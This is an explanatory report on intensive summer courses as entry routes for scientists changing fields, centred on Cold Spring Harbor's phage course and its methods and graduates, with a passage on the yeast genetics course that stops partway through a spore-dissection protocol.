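# Intensive summer courses and schools as entry routes for scientists changing fields

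## What intensive courses offer scientists who change fields

An intensive course teaches a field's methods full-time for one to twelve weeks, outside any degree, and its students and teachers usually live in the same place. Since the 1940s, scientists have used such courses to enter fields in which they had no training. Physicists learned to work with viruses and bacteria this way, and engineers and mathematicians learned to design electronic computers. More recently, similar programmes have brought people into AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. In this report, a field change means that a scientist trained in one discipline makes another the main subject of their research.

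The two best-known hosts of intensive courses are the Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL) at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, New York. Visiting professors now lead 30 advanced courses at Cold Spring Harbor, according to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course*.

### The obstacles facing a newcomer

In 1947, a good many physicists wanted to work on heredity but had never handled bacteria. Erwin Schrödinger's short book *What is Life?*, published in 1944, had said that biology was really physics. *Biophysics*, an essay on the history of that subject, describes the book's readers as physicists and physical chemists who were tired of war work and wanted a fresh outlet. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* notes that some were veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, already an eminent physicist, took the 1947 Cold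 Spring Harbor course on bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria.

A physicist who moves into bacteriology has plenty of mathematics but has had no occasion to learn ordinary laboratory skills, such as growing a pure culture, diluting it accurately and counting what survives. Written protocols help only up to a point, because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which skilled people use but have not put, or cannot fully put, into words. A yeast geneticist who separates the four spores of one cell under a microscope can describe the needle and the order of the movements, but a beginner who follows the description exactly will probably still lose spores.

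Choosing a research question is hard to learn from outside a field. A reader of Schrödinger knew that the nature of the gene was the great problem but could not tell which experiment might make progress on it within a year. By then, phage researchers had narrowed the problem to something they could measure, which was how a single particle infecting a bacterium gives rise to some 200 particles in half an hour. An outsider could have taken a long time to find a question that narrow.

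Newcomers also needed the right materials. Biologists often work on a model system, an organism or set-up that a research community agrees to study so that results can be compared. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) record that phage workers had settled on seven phages and one strain of bacteria by 1947. A newcomer who isolated some other virus at home would have produced results that nobody could compare with their own. Getting the right strains meant knowing somebody who kept them. The same acquaintances could also help when an experiment failed and later offer jobs.

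A few weeks at the bench beside an established researcher can also give an outsider a referee in the new field, which may help with admission to a doctoral programme. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was aiming at a subject other than that of their last degree. After allowing for grades, test scores and demographic factors, the average change of subject was associated with a chance of admission 0.80 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 15.0%. This is a modest handicap, about the same as that of an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower. It appeared to shrink by roughly three quarters when one of the applicant's referees published in the target field, although this difference was not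 statistically significant on the study's main measure. Such a letter may also be a sign of earlier work in the field, so the letter itself may not be what sways the committee.

### Routes into a new field

A second degree is the slowest and most complete route. In 2024 the median new doctor in the biological and biomedical sciences had taken 5.8 years from the start of the doctoral programme and was 30.4 years old, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*. The center's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* puts the time from the start of graduate school in these sciences at 6.2 years in 1974, 7.3 in 1994 and 6.4 in 2024, so the wait has hardly changed in half a century. These medians describe mainly people taking a first doctorate, and a trained physicist might be quicker.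 But Xiang and colleagues found that, at any given moment, the average student who had changed subject was 10.7% less likely to graduate than a fellow student who had not, and had no advantage in publications or citations.

Fees are seldom the main expense, since nine in ten of the biologists who graduated in 2024 had some of their tuition waived. Lost income matters more. The US National Institutes of Health's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026) lists yearly stipends of $29,364 for doctoral students and $63,480 for new postdoctoral researchers. A physicist with a doctorate would therefore give up about $34,000 for each year spent as a student again.

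A postdoctoral post avoids that loss and takes two or three years. It is hard to get, because a laboratory head must be willing to take on somebody who cannot yet do the work. Some funders pay for scientists to change fields this way. The Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP), which funds life science research, reserves one type of three-year fellowship for people whose doctorates are in physics, chemistry, engineering or another subject outside biology. HFSP's *Fellowships Awarded to 55 Pioneering Postdoctoral Scientists from 26 Nations* reports 746 applicants in 2026 for this type and the ordinary one combined, of whom about 7% succeeded. Schmidt Science Fellows must work in a different area from their doctorate and receive $110,000 a year for up to two years, according to *Schmidt Science Fellowship*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco.

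Self-study costs almost nothing and can teach a physicist much of the theory of a subject. It works poorly for laboratory techniques, because nobody is there to correct the reader's mistakes, and the literature alone is a poor guide to which questions researchers are still pursuing. Self-study works better in fields whose experiments run on a computer, since the newcomer can download most of the materials. At a conference, a visitor can meet many of a field's leading researchers in a few days and hear what they are working on, but the speakers are addressing colleagues who already know the methods.

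An intensive course fits into a summer. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Genetics Courses & Workshops*, its 2027 bench courses last about three weeks each, and applications are due in March. For one Woods Hole course, MBL's *Financial and Course Support* lists tuition of $8,035 and room and board of $4,410, or $12,445 in total. Every student on that course who asked for aid in 2026 received some. Aid from the laboratory typically covers between half and all of a student's need, though holders of certain visas are ineligible. Lark (2015) was a student in the early days of the phage course when Szilard steered him towards it. He recalled asking Cold Spring Harbor for work to pay the tuition. The laboratory had no jobs, but he was admitted to the course.

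| Route | Time | Money | What the newcomer gains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second degree | Five to six years for a doctorate | Low fees, large loss of income | Techniques, contacts, materials, a credential | Little |
| Postdoctoral post | Two to three years | Paid | One laboratory's techniques and materials, publications | Breadth |
| Self-study | Months or years, part-time | Books | Theory and vocabulary | Bench technique, contacts, materials, a credential |
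| Conference | A few days | Fee and travel | Contacts, news of current questions | Techniques, materials, a credential |
| Intensive course | One to twelve weeks | About $12,000 at Woods Hole before aid | Basic techniques, contacts, often materials | Long practice, a credential, a job |

Intensive courses can be combined with other routes into a field. A physicist who finishes a three-week genetics course is not yet a geneticist and still needs a laboratory to work in. But the course may be enough to persuade the head of a laboratory to offer a postdoctoral post, or to persuade the physicist that the subject is not for them before they spend six years on it.

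### Four formats

Bench courses address a newcomer's lack of technique most directly. Students carry out the field's methods themselves while instructors stand by to correct them. Cold Spring Harbor has taught phage and bacterial genetics this way since 1945, according to Maloy's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*. Students in the laboratory's present-day yeast course isolate mutants, separate spores, sequence whole genomes and run fluctuation assays, in which they grow many small cultures side by side and estimate the mutation rate from how much the number of mutants varies between them. The techniques are also in a published manual, according to the Saccharomyces Genome Database's *Apply Now for the 2025 Yeast Genetics and Genomics Course* (2025).

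A lecture school brings experts and students together for several weeks of connected lectures, problems and much discussion. This format suits subjects whose methods students can practise with pencil and paper. Examples include the Moore School Lectures of 1946, on the design of electronic computers, and the schools that European physicists founded after the war at Les Houches in the French Alps, Varenna on Lake Como and Cargèse in Corsica.

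Participants in a project school usually come from several disciplines. They form small teams and try to answer a question or build a device before the school ends. The complex systems school at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico works this way, as does the workshop in Telluride, Colorado, where engineers and neuroscientists build machines modelled on nervous systems.

In a mentored research programme, each newcomer carries out a project under an established researcher, often for two or three months. MATS and PIBBSS, both in AI alignment, are examples. ARENA, in the same field, is closer to a bench course, with programming exercises instead of laboratory work.

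The formats differ most in whether anyone knows the result in advance. On a bench course, the instructor generally knows how the experiment should turn out and can tell a student's mistake from a surprising result. At a project school, nobody knows whether the project will work, but failure matters little because the project lasts only a few weeks. A mentor usually wants the result for their own research, so they hold the newcomer's work to something close to the field's real standards. In practice, courses mix formats freely. The 2025 yeast course, for example, had thirteen invited speakers as well as experiments.

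### Three kinds of student

People in the same laboratory course may have come for quite different reasons, and not all of them are changing fields. An outsider is entering from another discipline and intends to stay; the physicist of 1947 is the clearest example. An insider already belongs to the discipline and is catching up with what colleagues elsewhere know. A specialist wants one technique for a settled research subject and will return to that subject afterwards.

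The yeast course recruits both outsiders and insiders. The Saccharomyces Genome Database encourages applications from outsiders such as scientists moving into bench work from mathematics, computing or engineering. It equally encourages researchers from small laboratories where the fundamentals of yeast genetics are hard to learn, and teachers who want to use yeast in undergraduate classes. Many of these researchers and teachers are insiders, and a teacher who leaves with a good practical class has met their goal without changing fields.

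The number of specialists has grown as techniques have spread between disciplines. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* gives the example of machine learning, which was mentioned in 1,487 publications in the biomedical database PubMed in 2012 and in 30,684 in 2022. Life scientists say they most lack training in computing and data management. A cell biologist who spends a week learning to analyse images with machine learning has not changed fields.

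Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training*, followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences, 48 of whom had attended short courses around the start of their degrees, and found no detectable benefit on any of 115 measures. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, replied that the result puzzled people who run such courses. But all 294 students were already in the field and had years of supervised laboratory work ahead, during which those who had not attended a short course could learn what it taught. The result therefore does not carry over to a physicist who moves into the life sciences without those years of training ahead.

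Scientists who change fields vary in how far they move. More than half of the changes of subject that Xiang and colleagues could measure were smaller than the average, often between closely related fields such as electrical engineering and computer science. Even among the longest moves, the most common was from physics to astronomy. A course full of people who have formally changed discipline may therefore include few who have moved as far as from nuclear physics to the study of bacteria.

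### Judging what a course achieved

Organisers often list their courses' distinguished former students, but even an impressive list does not show how much the course contributed to their success. The selection effect is the part of a course's good outcomes that comes from who was admitted. If the organisers choose able people who are already determined to enter the field, many will do well in it whatever happens during the summer. The training effect is the part that the course caused, by teaching skills, making introductions or changing somebody's mind.

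Separating the effect of training from the effect of selection requires knowing what the participants would have done had they not attended. Historians and evaluators can't observe this directly, so they estimate it, for example from the careers of similar applicants who were not admitted. Suppose that 30 of 100 former students work in the new field ten years later, and that 20 of them would have done so anyway. The training then accounts for ten careers, and crediting it with all 30 would overstate its effect threefold.

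To assess any course, we need to know who attended, what they did each day and what they did afterwards. Applications and class lists can show how many students came from other fields and how distant those fields were. Eight hours at the bench and eight hours of lectures teach different things, and a prospectus may not make clear which the students had. Later publications and jobs are better evidence of what students did afterwards than their satisfaction on the last day, when nearly everybody is pleased.

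The last question, what these scientists would probably have done without the course, is the hardest to answer. Often the course mainly affected when they changed fields. A determined physicist in 1947 could have got strains from a friendly bacteriologist and learned the work by trial and error in a year or two. A course saved that physicist time, but for someone less determined or with fewer friends, it may have decided whether they entered biology at all.

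## The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor

The phage course ran every summer from 1945 to 1970. It lasted three weeks, and admission required mathematics but no biology. Max Delbrück, who started it, had himself moved from theoretical physics to biology.

### How the course began

Delbrück became interested in the physics of the gene while working in Berlin in the 1930s. His open dislike of the Nazi regime was blocking his academic career, and Genes to Genomes, a blog of the Genetics Society of America, describes learning the latest genetics as his back-up plan. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. There he met the biochemist Emory Ellis, who was growing phages, and they published a simple way to measure how a phage multiplies. According to *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), part of a National Academy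 of Sciences memoir of Delbrück, the electron microscopist Thomas Anderson remembered three of these early papers as a "little green island of logic" in a muddled literature.

From 1940 Delbrück taught physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology. At the end of that year he met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy. Luria had become interested in phage by chance, after he got talking on a stalled tram to a microbiologist who was using phages to measure the bacteria in the Tiber. Delbrück and Luria did experiments together at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1941. In 1943 they brought in Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist from St. Louis, and the three became the core of a loose network known as the phage group. The three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

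Newcomers to phage research had little competition from geneticists. Haber (2023), in *101 years ago*, recounts that the fruit fly geneticist Hermann Muller predicted in the early 1920s that bacteria and their phages would reveal the nature of the gene. Few geneticists acted on the idea. Lederberg (1995), in *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli*, recalled that microbes were almost unknown territory to geneticists before the Second World War.

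Milislav Demerec, who directed the laboratory from 1941, gave up fruit flies for bacteria and phages, and he had the buildings to house a course. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) tentatively credits Luria with the idea that a course could bring people into the field. According to the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945), the practical reason for the course was that phage work had aroused some interest among biologists, but very few people knew the techniques. The laboratory mailed an outline to scientists who might want to learn them.

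Phage appealed to physicists for several reasons. A phage does almost nothing except infect a bacterium and multiply, so an experimenter can ignore most of the complexity of animals and plants. An experiment takes an afternoon, and the plates are ready to count the next morning. The virus is too small to see with an ordinary microscope, but its effects are visible to the naked eye, and the result of nearly every experiment is a number. Someone with no training in biology could predict that number with an equation and test the prediction within a day.

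### The agreement on seven phages

Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so their results were hard to compare. The annual report of the Long Island Biological Association (1946), which then ran the laboratory, gives an example. Mark Adams, a bacteriologist from New York University, found that a phage called T5 produced about 350 particles per infected bacterium in nutrient broth and none in a simpler medium. T5 turned out to need calcium, and when Adams added some to the simpler medium, the yield rose to between 50 and 100. If two laboratories had obtained such different figures with two different phages, nobody could have said whether the cause was the virus, the bacterium, the medium or a mistake.

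Delbrück therefore negotiated what his colleagues called the "phage treaty". Its parties agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and to grow them all on strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Researchers could then compare measurements made in Nashville with those made in St. Louis. Luckily, three of the seven, T2, T4 and T6, proved to be close relatives. In 1946 Delbrück and his assistant found that when two of these relatives infected the same bacterium, hereditary traits appeared to pass from one to the other. Anyone with the standard strains could repeat the experiment, and crosses between phages soon became a regular method.

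The agreement also had a drawback. All seven phages kill the bacteria in which they multiply, and the group at first paid little attention to phages that can lie dormant in a bacterium and its descendants for many generations, a condition called lysogeny. André Lwoff began studying lysogeny in Paris in about 1949. Giuseppe Bertani, a student on that summer's phage course, was soon working on a lysogenic strain too. The main theme of the last course was lambda, which can lie dormant and was not one of the seven phages, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1970* (1970).

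### Three weeks in the Davenport Laboratory

The first course ran from 23 July to 11 August 1945. Applicants had to be able to multiply and divide large numbers, and to know some calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The course outline warned of an admission test on these subjects and told students to plan no other work. Students spent half-days at the bench on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and half-days working out what their results meant on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. The laboratory took in $120 in tuition that summer, or about $20 for each of the six students.

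In the first session, students watched a cloudy culture of bacteria clear as phages destroyed it. They counted the phages in a concentrated stock, picked out bacteria that had survived the virus, and isolated a new phage from faeces. Over the following sessions they tested the surviving bacteria against several phages and measured how fast antibodies inactivated the viruses. They measured phage growth roughly in the fifth session and precisely in the seventh. In the ninth and last session, they infected bacteria with two different phages at once and saw one exclude the other. Delbrück was investigating exceptions to this exclusion that summer, so the nine half-day sessions took his students from basic techniques to a current research problem.

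The 1946 class had twelve students, who worked in pairs to save materials. Several were already highly qualified bacteriologists, and the teachers found that partners taught each other a good deal. The standard of work was much higher than in 1945, and Delbrück added more advanced experiments. One of the students, Adams, taught the course with Delbrück the next summer and took it over in 1948, after Delbrück had moved to Caltech.

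The course included new experiments almost every year. In 1949, students studied photoreactivation, in which visible light revives phages that ultraviolet light has inactivated (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1949). Albert Kelner, who took the course in 1947, had just discovered the effect in other microbes.

Seminars ran alongside the bench work. The speakers in 1948 included Luria, his colleague Renato Dulbecco and three of that summer's students, one of whom explained how to use an electron microscope. In 1950 a physicist on the course lectured on ionising radiation. Newcomers could therefore contribute knowledge from their old field while learning the new one.

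Some students stayed on after the three weeks to do research. Leo Szilard and Aaron Novick spent the rest of their 1947 visit crossing T2 with T4, with inconclusive results. In the summer of 1948, Gunther Stent, a physical chemist from the University of Illinois, derived an equation for the rate at which antibodies inactivate phage. Its curves agreed with his measurements on two phages and with published figures for a third.

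### The core methods

The plaque assay is the basic way to count phages. The experimenter dilutes a sample in steps, mixes a little of it with many bacteria and spreads the mixture over a dish of nutrient jelly. By the next day the bacteria have grown into a cloudy lawn. Wherever a phage landed, it and its descendants have killed the bacteria around them and left a clear spot, called a plaque. If 0.1 mL of a 10⁻⁷ dilution gives 150 plaques, the original sample contained 150 ÷ (0.1 × 10⁻⁷) = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ phages per mL. Chance alone makes a count of 150 vary by about its square root, 12, so the estimate is uncertain by roughly 8%. The method counts only phages that successfully infect bacteria, but by 1950 Luria could report that plaque counts and direct counts under the electron microscope agreed to within a factor of two.

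Further experiments require control over how many phages infect each bacterium. Phages strike at random, so some bacteria receive several and others none. If the average is *m* phages per cell, the Poisson distribution gives the share of bacteria that receive none as e⁻ᵐ. At an average of one, 37% of the bacteria receive no phage, 37% receive exactly one and 26% receive two or more. An experimenter who wants single infections therefore uses far fewer phages than bacteria. At an average of 0.1, only 9.5% of the bacteria become infected, but 95% of those carry just one phage. For mixed infections, the experimenter uses more phages than bacteria. At an average of five, fewer than 1% of the bacteria remain uninfected. The average can also be calculated from the share of uninfected bacteria. If 5% are uninfected, the average is −ln 0.05, or about three phages per cell. This assumes that all the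 bacteria are equally easy to hit, which is only roughly true.

Ellis and Delbrück's one-step growth experiment combines these two ideas to follow a single round of multiplication:

1. Mix phages with an excess of bacteria for a few minutes, so that most infected cells receive one phage.
2. Inactivate any phages still loose in the liquid with antibodies.
3. Dilute the mixture several thousandfold, so that newly released phages will rarely meet another bacterium.
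4. Take samples every few minutes and count the plaques.

An infected bacterium that has not yet burst makes one plaque, however many phages are inside it. The count therefore stays level at first, during the latent period, then climbs steeply as the cells burst, and levels off again. Dividing the final count by the initial one gives the burst size, the average number of phages released per cell. If early samples give 80 plaques and late ones 2,160, the burst size is 27. Seymour Cohen and Catherine Fowler, both students in 1946, reported a latent period of 21 minutes and a burst size of 25 to 30 for T2 in a simple medium.

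When phages attack a culture, a few bacteria survive and produce resistant offspring. The fluctuation test shows whether contact with the virus made the survivors resistant or whether they were already resistant mutants, a question Luria and Delbrück had begun to discuss in 1942. The cells cannot be compared directly before and after exposure, because exposing the bacteria to phage is the only way to find the survivors.

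Luria thought of growing many small, separate cultures and comparing the numbers of resistant bacteria in them. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant when exposed to it, and the numbers should differ little between cultures. If mutations happen during growth, the numbers depend on when they occur. A mutation ten divisions before exposure leaves about a thousand resistant cells, while a mutation one division before leaves two. Most cultures should then have few or no resistant cells, and an occasional one should have a great many.

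Luria wrote to Delbrück about the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück had worked out the mathematics. In one experiment in their 1943 paper, 11 of 20 cultures contained no resistant bacteria and one contained 107, with an average of about 11. If every cell had faced the same small chance of becoming resistant, only about one culture in 85,000 would have had no resistant bacteria. The resistant bacteria were therefore mutants. The share of cultures without any, 11/20, equals e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of mutations per culture. This makes m about 0.6, and dividing it by the number of bacteria in a culture gives the mutation rate per cell. The paper gave the first good evidence that bacteria inherit through genes, as animals and plants do. Many biologists at the time believed that bacteria just adapted to their surroundings.

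### The class of 1947

Enrolment rose from 6 in 1945 to 12 in 1946 and 15 in 1947, according to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1947). Physicists were never a majority in these years. The class of 1945 contained biochemists, a professor of bacteriology and one physicist, Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson, who later went back to physics in Iceland. Biochemists were the largest group in 1946.

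The class of 1947 had more physical scientists than either. The later careers of nine of its fifteen members are fairly clear.

| Student | Position in 1947 | Later work | Changed field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | Professor of biophysics, Chicago | Bacterial genetics with Novick, and arms control | Yes, but the move had begun before the course |
| Aaron Novick | Argonne National Laboratory | Bacterial genetics; founded a molecular biology institute in Oregon | Yes |
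| Richard Roberts | Carnegie Institution, Department of Terrestrial Magnetism | Biochemistry of bacteria | Yes |
| Philip Morrison | Physicist, Cornell | Astrophysics | No |
| Gerald Oster | Rockefeller Institute, Princeton | Physical chemistry | No |
| Geoffrey Beale | John Innes Horticultural Institution, London | Genetics of single-celled animals | No, already a geneticist |
| Albert Kelner | Bacteriologist on the laboratory's staff | Effects of light on microbes | No |
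| Albert Schatz | New York State Department of Health | Microbiology | No |
| Wolf Vishniac | Graduate student, Hopkins Marine Station | Microbiology, including a device to detect life on Mars | No |

The other six were Margaret Grieg of Vanderbilt's medical school, two research assistants, a fellow from Iceland, a bacteriologist at the University of Pennsylvania and a student from Princeton. None of them became well known in phage research.

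Three of the fifteen students in the class changed fields, but the course did not start all three changes. Szilard was already a professor of biophysics when he arrived. Roberts, a nuclear physicist, came from a department that was setting up a biophysics group at about that time. The clearest case of a change that started with the course is Novick, who had a doctorate in chemistry and had worked on the atomic bomb. Three years after the course, he and Szilard were measuring mutation rates with the chemostat, a vessel they had built to keep bacteria growing in constant conditions at a rate the experimenter chooses.

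Their laboratory in Chicago then sent a student of its own, Gordon Lark, who was eighteen when he took the course in 1949. Lark recalled that Adams gave him work washing dishes. In 1950 Lark returned for Cold Spring Harbor's new course in bacterial genetics.

### Benzer and the overall record

Seymour Benzer came to the course in 1948 from the physics department at Purdue University, where he had written his doctoral thesis on semiconductors. The class list from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948) also includes Stent. Both men made their careers in biology, but neither began independent work in the field directly after the course. Benzer spent a year at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, two with Delbrück at Caltech and one with Lwoff in Paris. By the summer of 1950, the phage group was discussing Benzer's findings on ultraviolet light.

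Back at Purdue in the mid-1950s, Benzer did the work that made him famous, showing that the gene has many separable parts. Geneticists had often treated it as indivisible. He used T4 mutants that grow on strain B of *E. coli* but not on a second strain. He crossed two mutants on strain B and spread the offspring on the second strain, where only phages that had regained the normal gene by combining undamaged parts from both parents could form plaques. By counting these plaques, he could detect one such phage among millions and work out how far apart the two mutations lay within the gene. His experiments relied on the plaque assay, which he had practised in the first days of the course.

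The National Academy of Sciences memoir counts 26 annual courses and well over 400 students. Of the 130 or so who attended the first ten courses, at least 30 (about 23%) became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. The 30 probably include people such as Norton Zinder, who was already a graduate student in bacterial genetics when he took the course in 1949, so the figure doesn't measure how many students changed fields. It also doesn't show how many of the 30 would have entered the field without the course. The memoir says only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest.

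Many of the remaining hundred had no need to become phage workers. Of the 61 students who had taken the course by 1949, 35 held doctorates, and a bacteriology professor who learned to use phage in his existing research had achieved his aim.

### Phage meetings and Adams's manual

Delbrück also organised meetings where phage workers could exchange results before publication. The first, at Nashville in 1947, attracted eight people. The fourth took place at Cold Spring Harbor in August 1950. About 35 people attended, roughly half of whom had travelled some distance (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1950). Novick described the chemostat. Anderson showed stereoscopic pictures of phages attached to bacteria by their tails. Delbrück presented evidence that T2 consists of a genetic part and another part that it discards early in infection. Two years later Hershey and Martha Chase confirmed something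 very like this by showing that mainly DNA enters the cell, while most of the protein stays outside.

The meeting ended with beer, pizza and a mock trial of Delbrück for spitting into his cultures. The judge was Robert Loevinger, a physicist who had taken the course a few weeks before. The jury found Delbrück guilty, and the court sentenced him to twenty years' hard labour at the "California Penitentiary of Technology".

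The meetings gave former students a reason to come back, which was useful to those from other disciplines. After a three-week course, a newcomer who went home to a physics department might have nobody to talk to about phage. The meetings continued at Cold Spring Harbor every year until 1981, with hundreds of participants. Interest was already growing quickly by 1953, when 272 scientists attended the laboratory's symposium on viruses (Cobb, 2013).

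The methods also spread in print. The procedures Adams taught form a long appendix to his book *Bacteriophages*, which came out in 1959, three years after his death. It was the standard manual for years. A laboratory that had never sent anyone to Cold Spring Harbor could now follow the same protocols with the same strains. Maloy thinks such manuals greatly extended the influence of the Cold Spring Harbor courses. Delbrück took the format to Germany, where the institute he helped set up at Cologne ran a yearly phage course from 1962, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*.

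### How important was the phage group?

Members of the group have described its influence in sweeping terms. The introduction to *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, their 1966 book of memoirs for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday, compared Cold Spring Harbor and Caltech to Mecca and Medina. According to Caltech's magazine in 1969, taking the phage course had become the "sine qua non" for the field. *Blue Skies Bench Space*, a more recent popular history, traces almost every line of teachers and students in American molecular biology back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey.

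John Kendrew, who had won a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of a protein, pointed out in a 1967 review of the birthday book that molecular biology had another origin, in British laboratories that used X-rays to study the shapes of large molecules. Seymour Cohen, the biochemist from the class of 1946, later argued that histories of the field gave biochemists too little credit. In the 1980s the historian Pnina Abir-Am went further, arguing that scientists wrote commemorative histories of this sort partly to legitimise a new discipline by giving it founders and a birthplace, and that historians had been too ready to accept them. Lily Kay, another historian, stressed the money and policy of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had backed this kind of biology since the 1930s. The foundation paid for Delbrück's move to America and half his salary at Vanderbilt, and several of the course's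 foreign students held its fellowships.

Replying to Kendrew in 1968, Stent accepted that there had been two schools, one studying structure and the other genetic information, but he credited the information school, to which the phage group belonged, with the more revolutionary ideas. He had some grounds for this, since the experiments Haber once felt he had to teach in molecular genetics include the fluctuation test, Hershey and Chase's experiment and Benzer's mapping of the gene, all by members of the group. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Mullins (1972) used the group as his model of how a new research field forms. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, few groups of this kind succeed, and success depends on having a research programme.

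The critics are right about molecular biology as a whole. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a British expert group of 1968 that defined the subject as explaining the structure, organisation and function of cells in chemical and physical terms. Phage genetics is only one part of that subject. The phage group was also slow to take up chemistry. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute showed, without using phage, that DNA could carry hereditary traits between bacteria. Rollin Hotchkiss and Harriet Taylor, who worked on the same problem at the institute, took the phage course in 1945 and 1946. Hotchkiss later demonstrated the DNA transfer to students at Cold Spring Harbor, so knowledge passed in both directions.

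Claims about the course's influence are more exaggerated than claims about the phage group's. An apprenticeship with one of the group's founders was just as good a way into the field. James Watson was at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1948, but as a researcher from Indiana University, where he was Luria's doctoral student, and his name is not on the class list. Dulbecco also entered the field through Luria's laboratory, and he lectured to the class of 1948 without having taken the course.

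Others needed neither the course nor the group. Joshua Lederberg, who discovered that bacteria can exchange genes, had learned his methods from Edward Tatum at Yale. Zinder was Lederberg's student, so he was not trained in the line of Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. Lwoff met the phage group at the 1946 symposium and, as quoted in the National Academy of Sciences memoir, "swallowed everything with enthusiasm", but he never took the course. Jacques Monod, who attended the same symposium, built up his study of gene regulation at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Francis Crick, like many of the course's best-known students, was a physicist who moved into biology. He did so in 1947 on a research studentship in Cambridge, where he spent two years studying the physical properties of cells before joining the X-ray group in which he would meet Watson.

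## The yeast genetics and molecular cloning courses

By 1970 many of the biologists who had worked out the basics of molecular genetics in phages and bacteria were moving on to more complicated organisms. Seymour Benzer and Gunther Stent had taken the phage course together in 1948, and now Benzer was turning to the behaviour of fruit flies and Stent to the nervous system of the leech. Cold Spring Harbor started a course on yeast that summer and added one on cloning animal and plant genes in 1980. Like the phage course, both consisted of three weeks at the bench. The yeast course introduced biologists to a new organism, while the cloning course taught a technique they could use on whatever they already studied.

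### Why biologists wanted to work on yeast

Unlike bacteria, animals, plants and fungi keep their DNA in a nucleus. By the late 1960s it was clear that cells with a nucleus also control their genes differently, so experiments on *E. coli* could not explain how a mouse cell switches its genes on and off. Mouse cells were also hard to study genetically. Leland Hartwell, who had learned genetics on bacteria, tried and failed three times in the 1960s to set up a genetic system in animal cells, as Langer (2016) recounts in a history of yeast research.

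Baker's yeast was a compromise between bacteria and animals. It has a nucleus and reproduces sexually, but it grows as single cells that form colonies on a dish, so a bacterial geneticist could keep using familiar methods. Its genome has about 12 million base pairs (the units of DNA), less than three times as many as *E. coli*'s, while a mouse's has about 650 times as many as *E. coli*'s. Biochemists could also buy yeast cheaply in bulk.

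*Getting Started with Yeast* (Sherman, 2003) explains why it is useful that yeast cells can live with either one set of chromosomes (haploid) or two (diploid). A mutation shows at once in a haploid cell because no second copy of the gene hides it. Geneticists can use diploids to test whether two mutations affect the same gene. If two mutants with the same defect produce a normal diploid, each has usually supplied a working copy of the gene broken in the other.

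### Fink and Sherman's course

The first yeast course ran from 14 June to 4 July 1970 and had ten students. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reasoned that biochemists and geneticists now had to learn each other's fields, which the rigid curricula of most universities made difficult. The main instructors were Gerald Fink of Cornell University and Fred Sherman of the University of Rochester, who taught the course together for 17 summers.

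Students in 1970 isolated mutants and did biochemical experiments on those with defective mitochondria, the structures in which cells release energy from food. They also mapped genes by analysing the spores from crosses, studying how chromosomes exchange pieces during ordinary cell division, and using X-rays to measure distances within a single gene. Fincham's review of *The Early Days of Yeast Genetics* (1994) sums up Fink's memories of the course as "part slave camp and part general riot". According to the University of Rochester Medical Center, Sherman was always inventing cheap gadgets to replace the course's expensive equipment.

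The most distinctive skill was tetrad dissection, which means separating the four spores that one yeast cell produces. A typical experiment, following Sherman's instructions, goes like this:

1. Mix haploid cells of opposite mating types, one strain unable to make the nutrient arginine and the other unable to make histidine. Leave them at 30°C overnight, so that pairs of cells fuse into diploids.
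2. Spread the mixture on a medium that contains neither nutrient. Only the diploids grow, because each parent has supplied the gene that the other lacked.
3. Move the diploids to a medium that starves them. Many of them form four haploid spores inside a small sac.
4. Dissolve the walls of the sacs with an enzyme for about ten minutes, while the four spores still cling together. Do not shake the tube, or spores from different sacs may mix.
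5. Streak the liquid on a dish of nutrient jelly and find a cluster of four spores under the microscope. Pick it up on the tip of a glass needle and set it down at least 5 mm from the streak.
6. Leave one spore there and carry the other three 5 mm further. Leave one and carry two, then leave one and carry the last, to make a row of four.
7. Wait three days for each spore to grow into a colony. Then transfer some of each colony to dishes without arginine and dishes without histidine, and see which ones grow.

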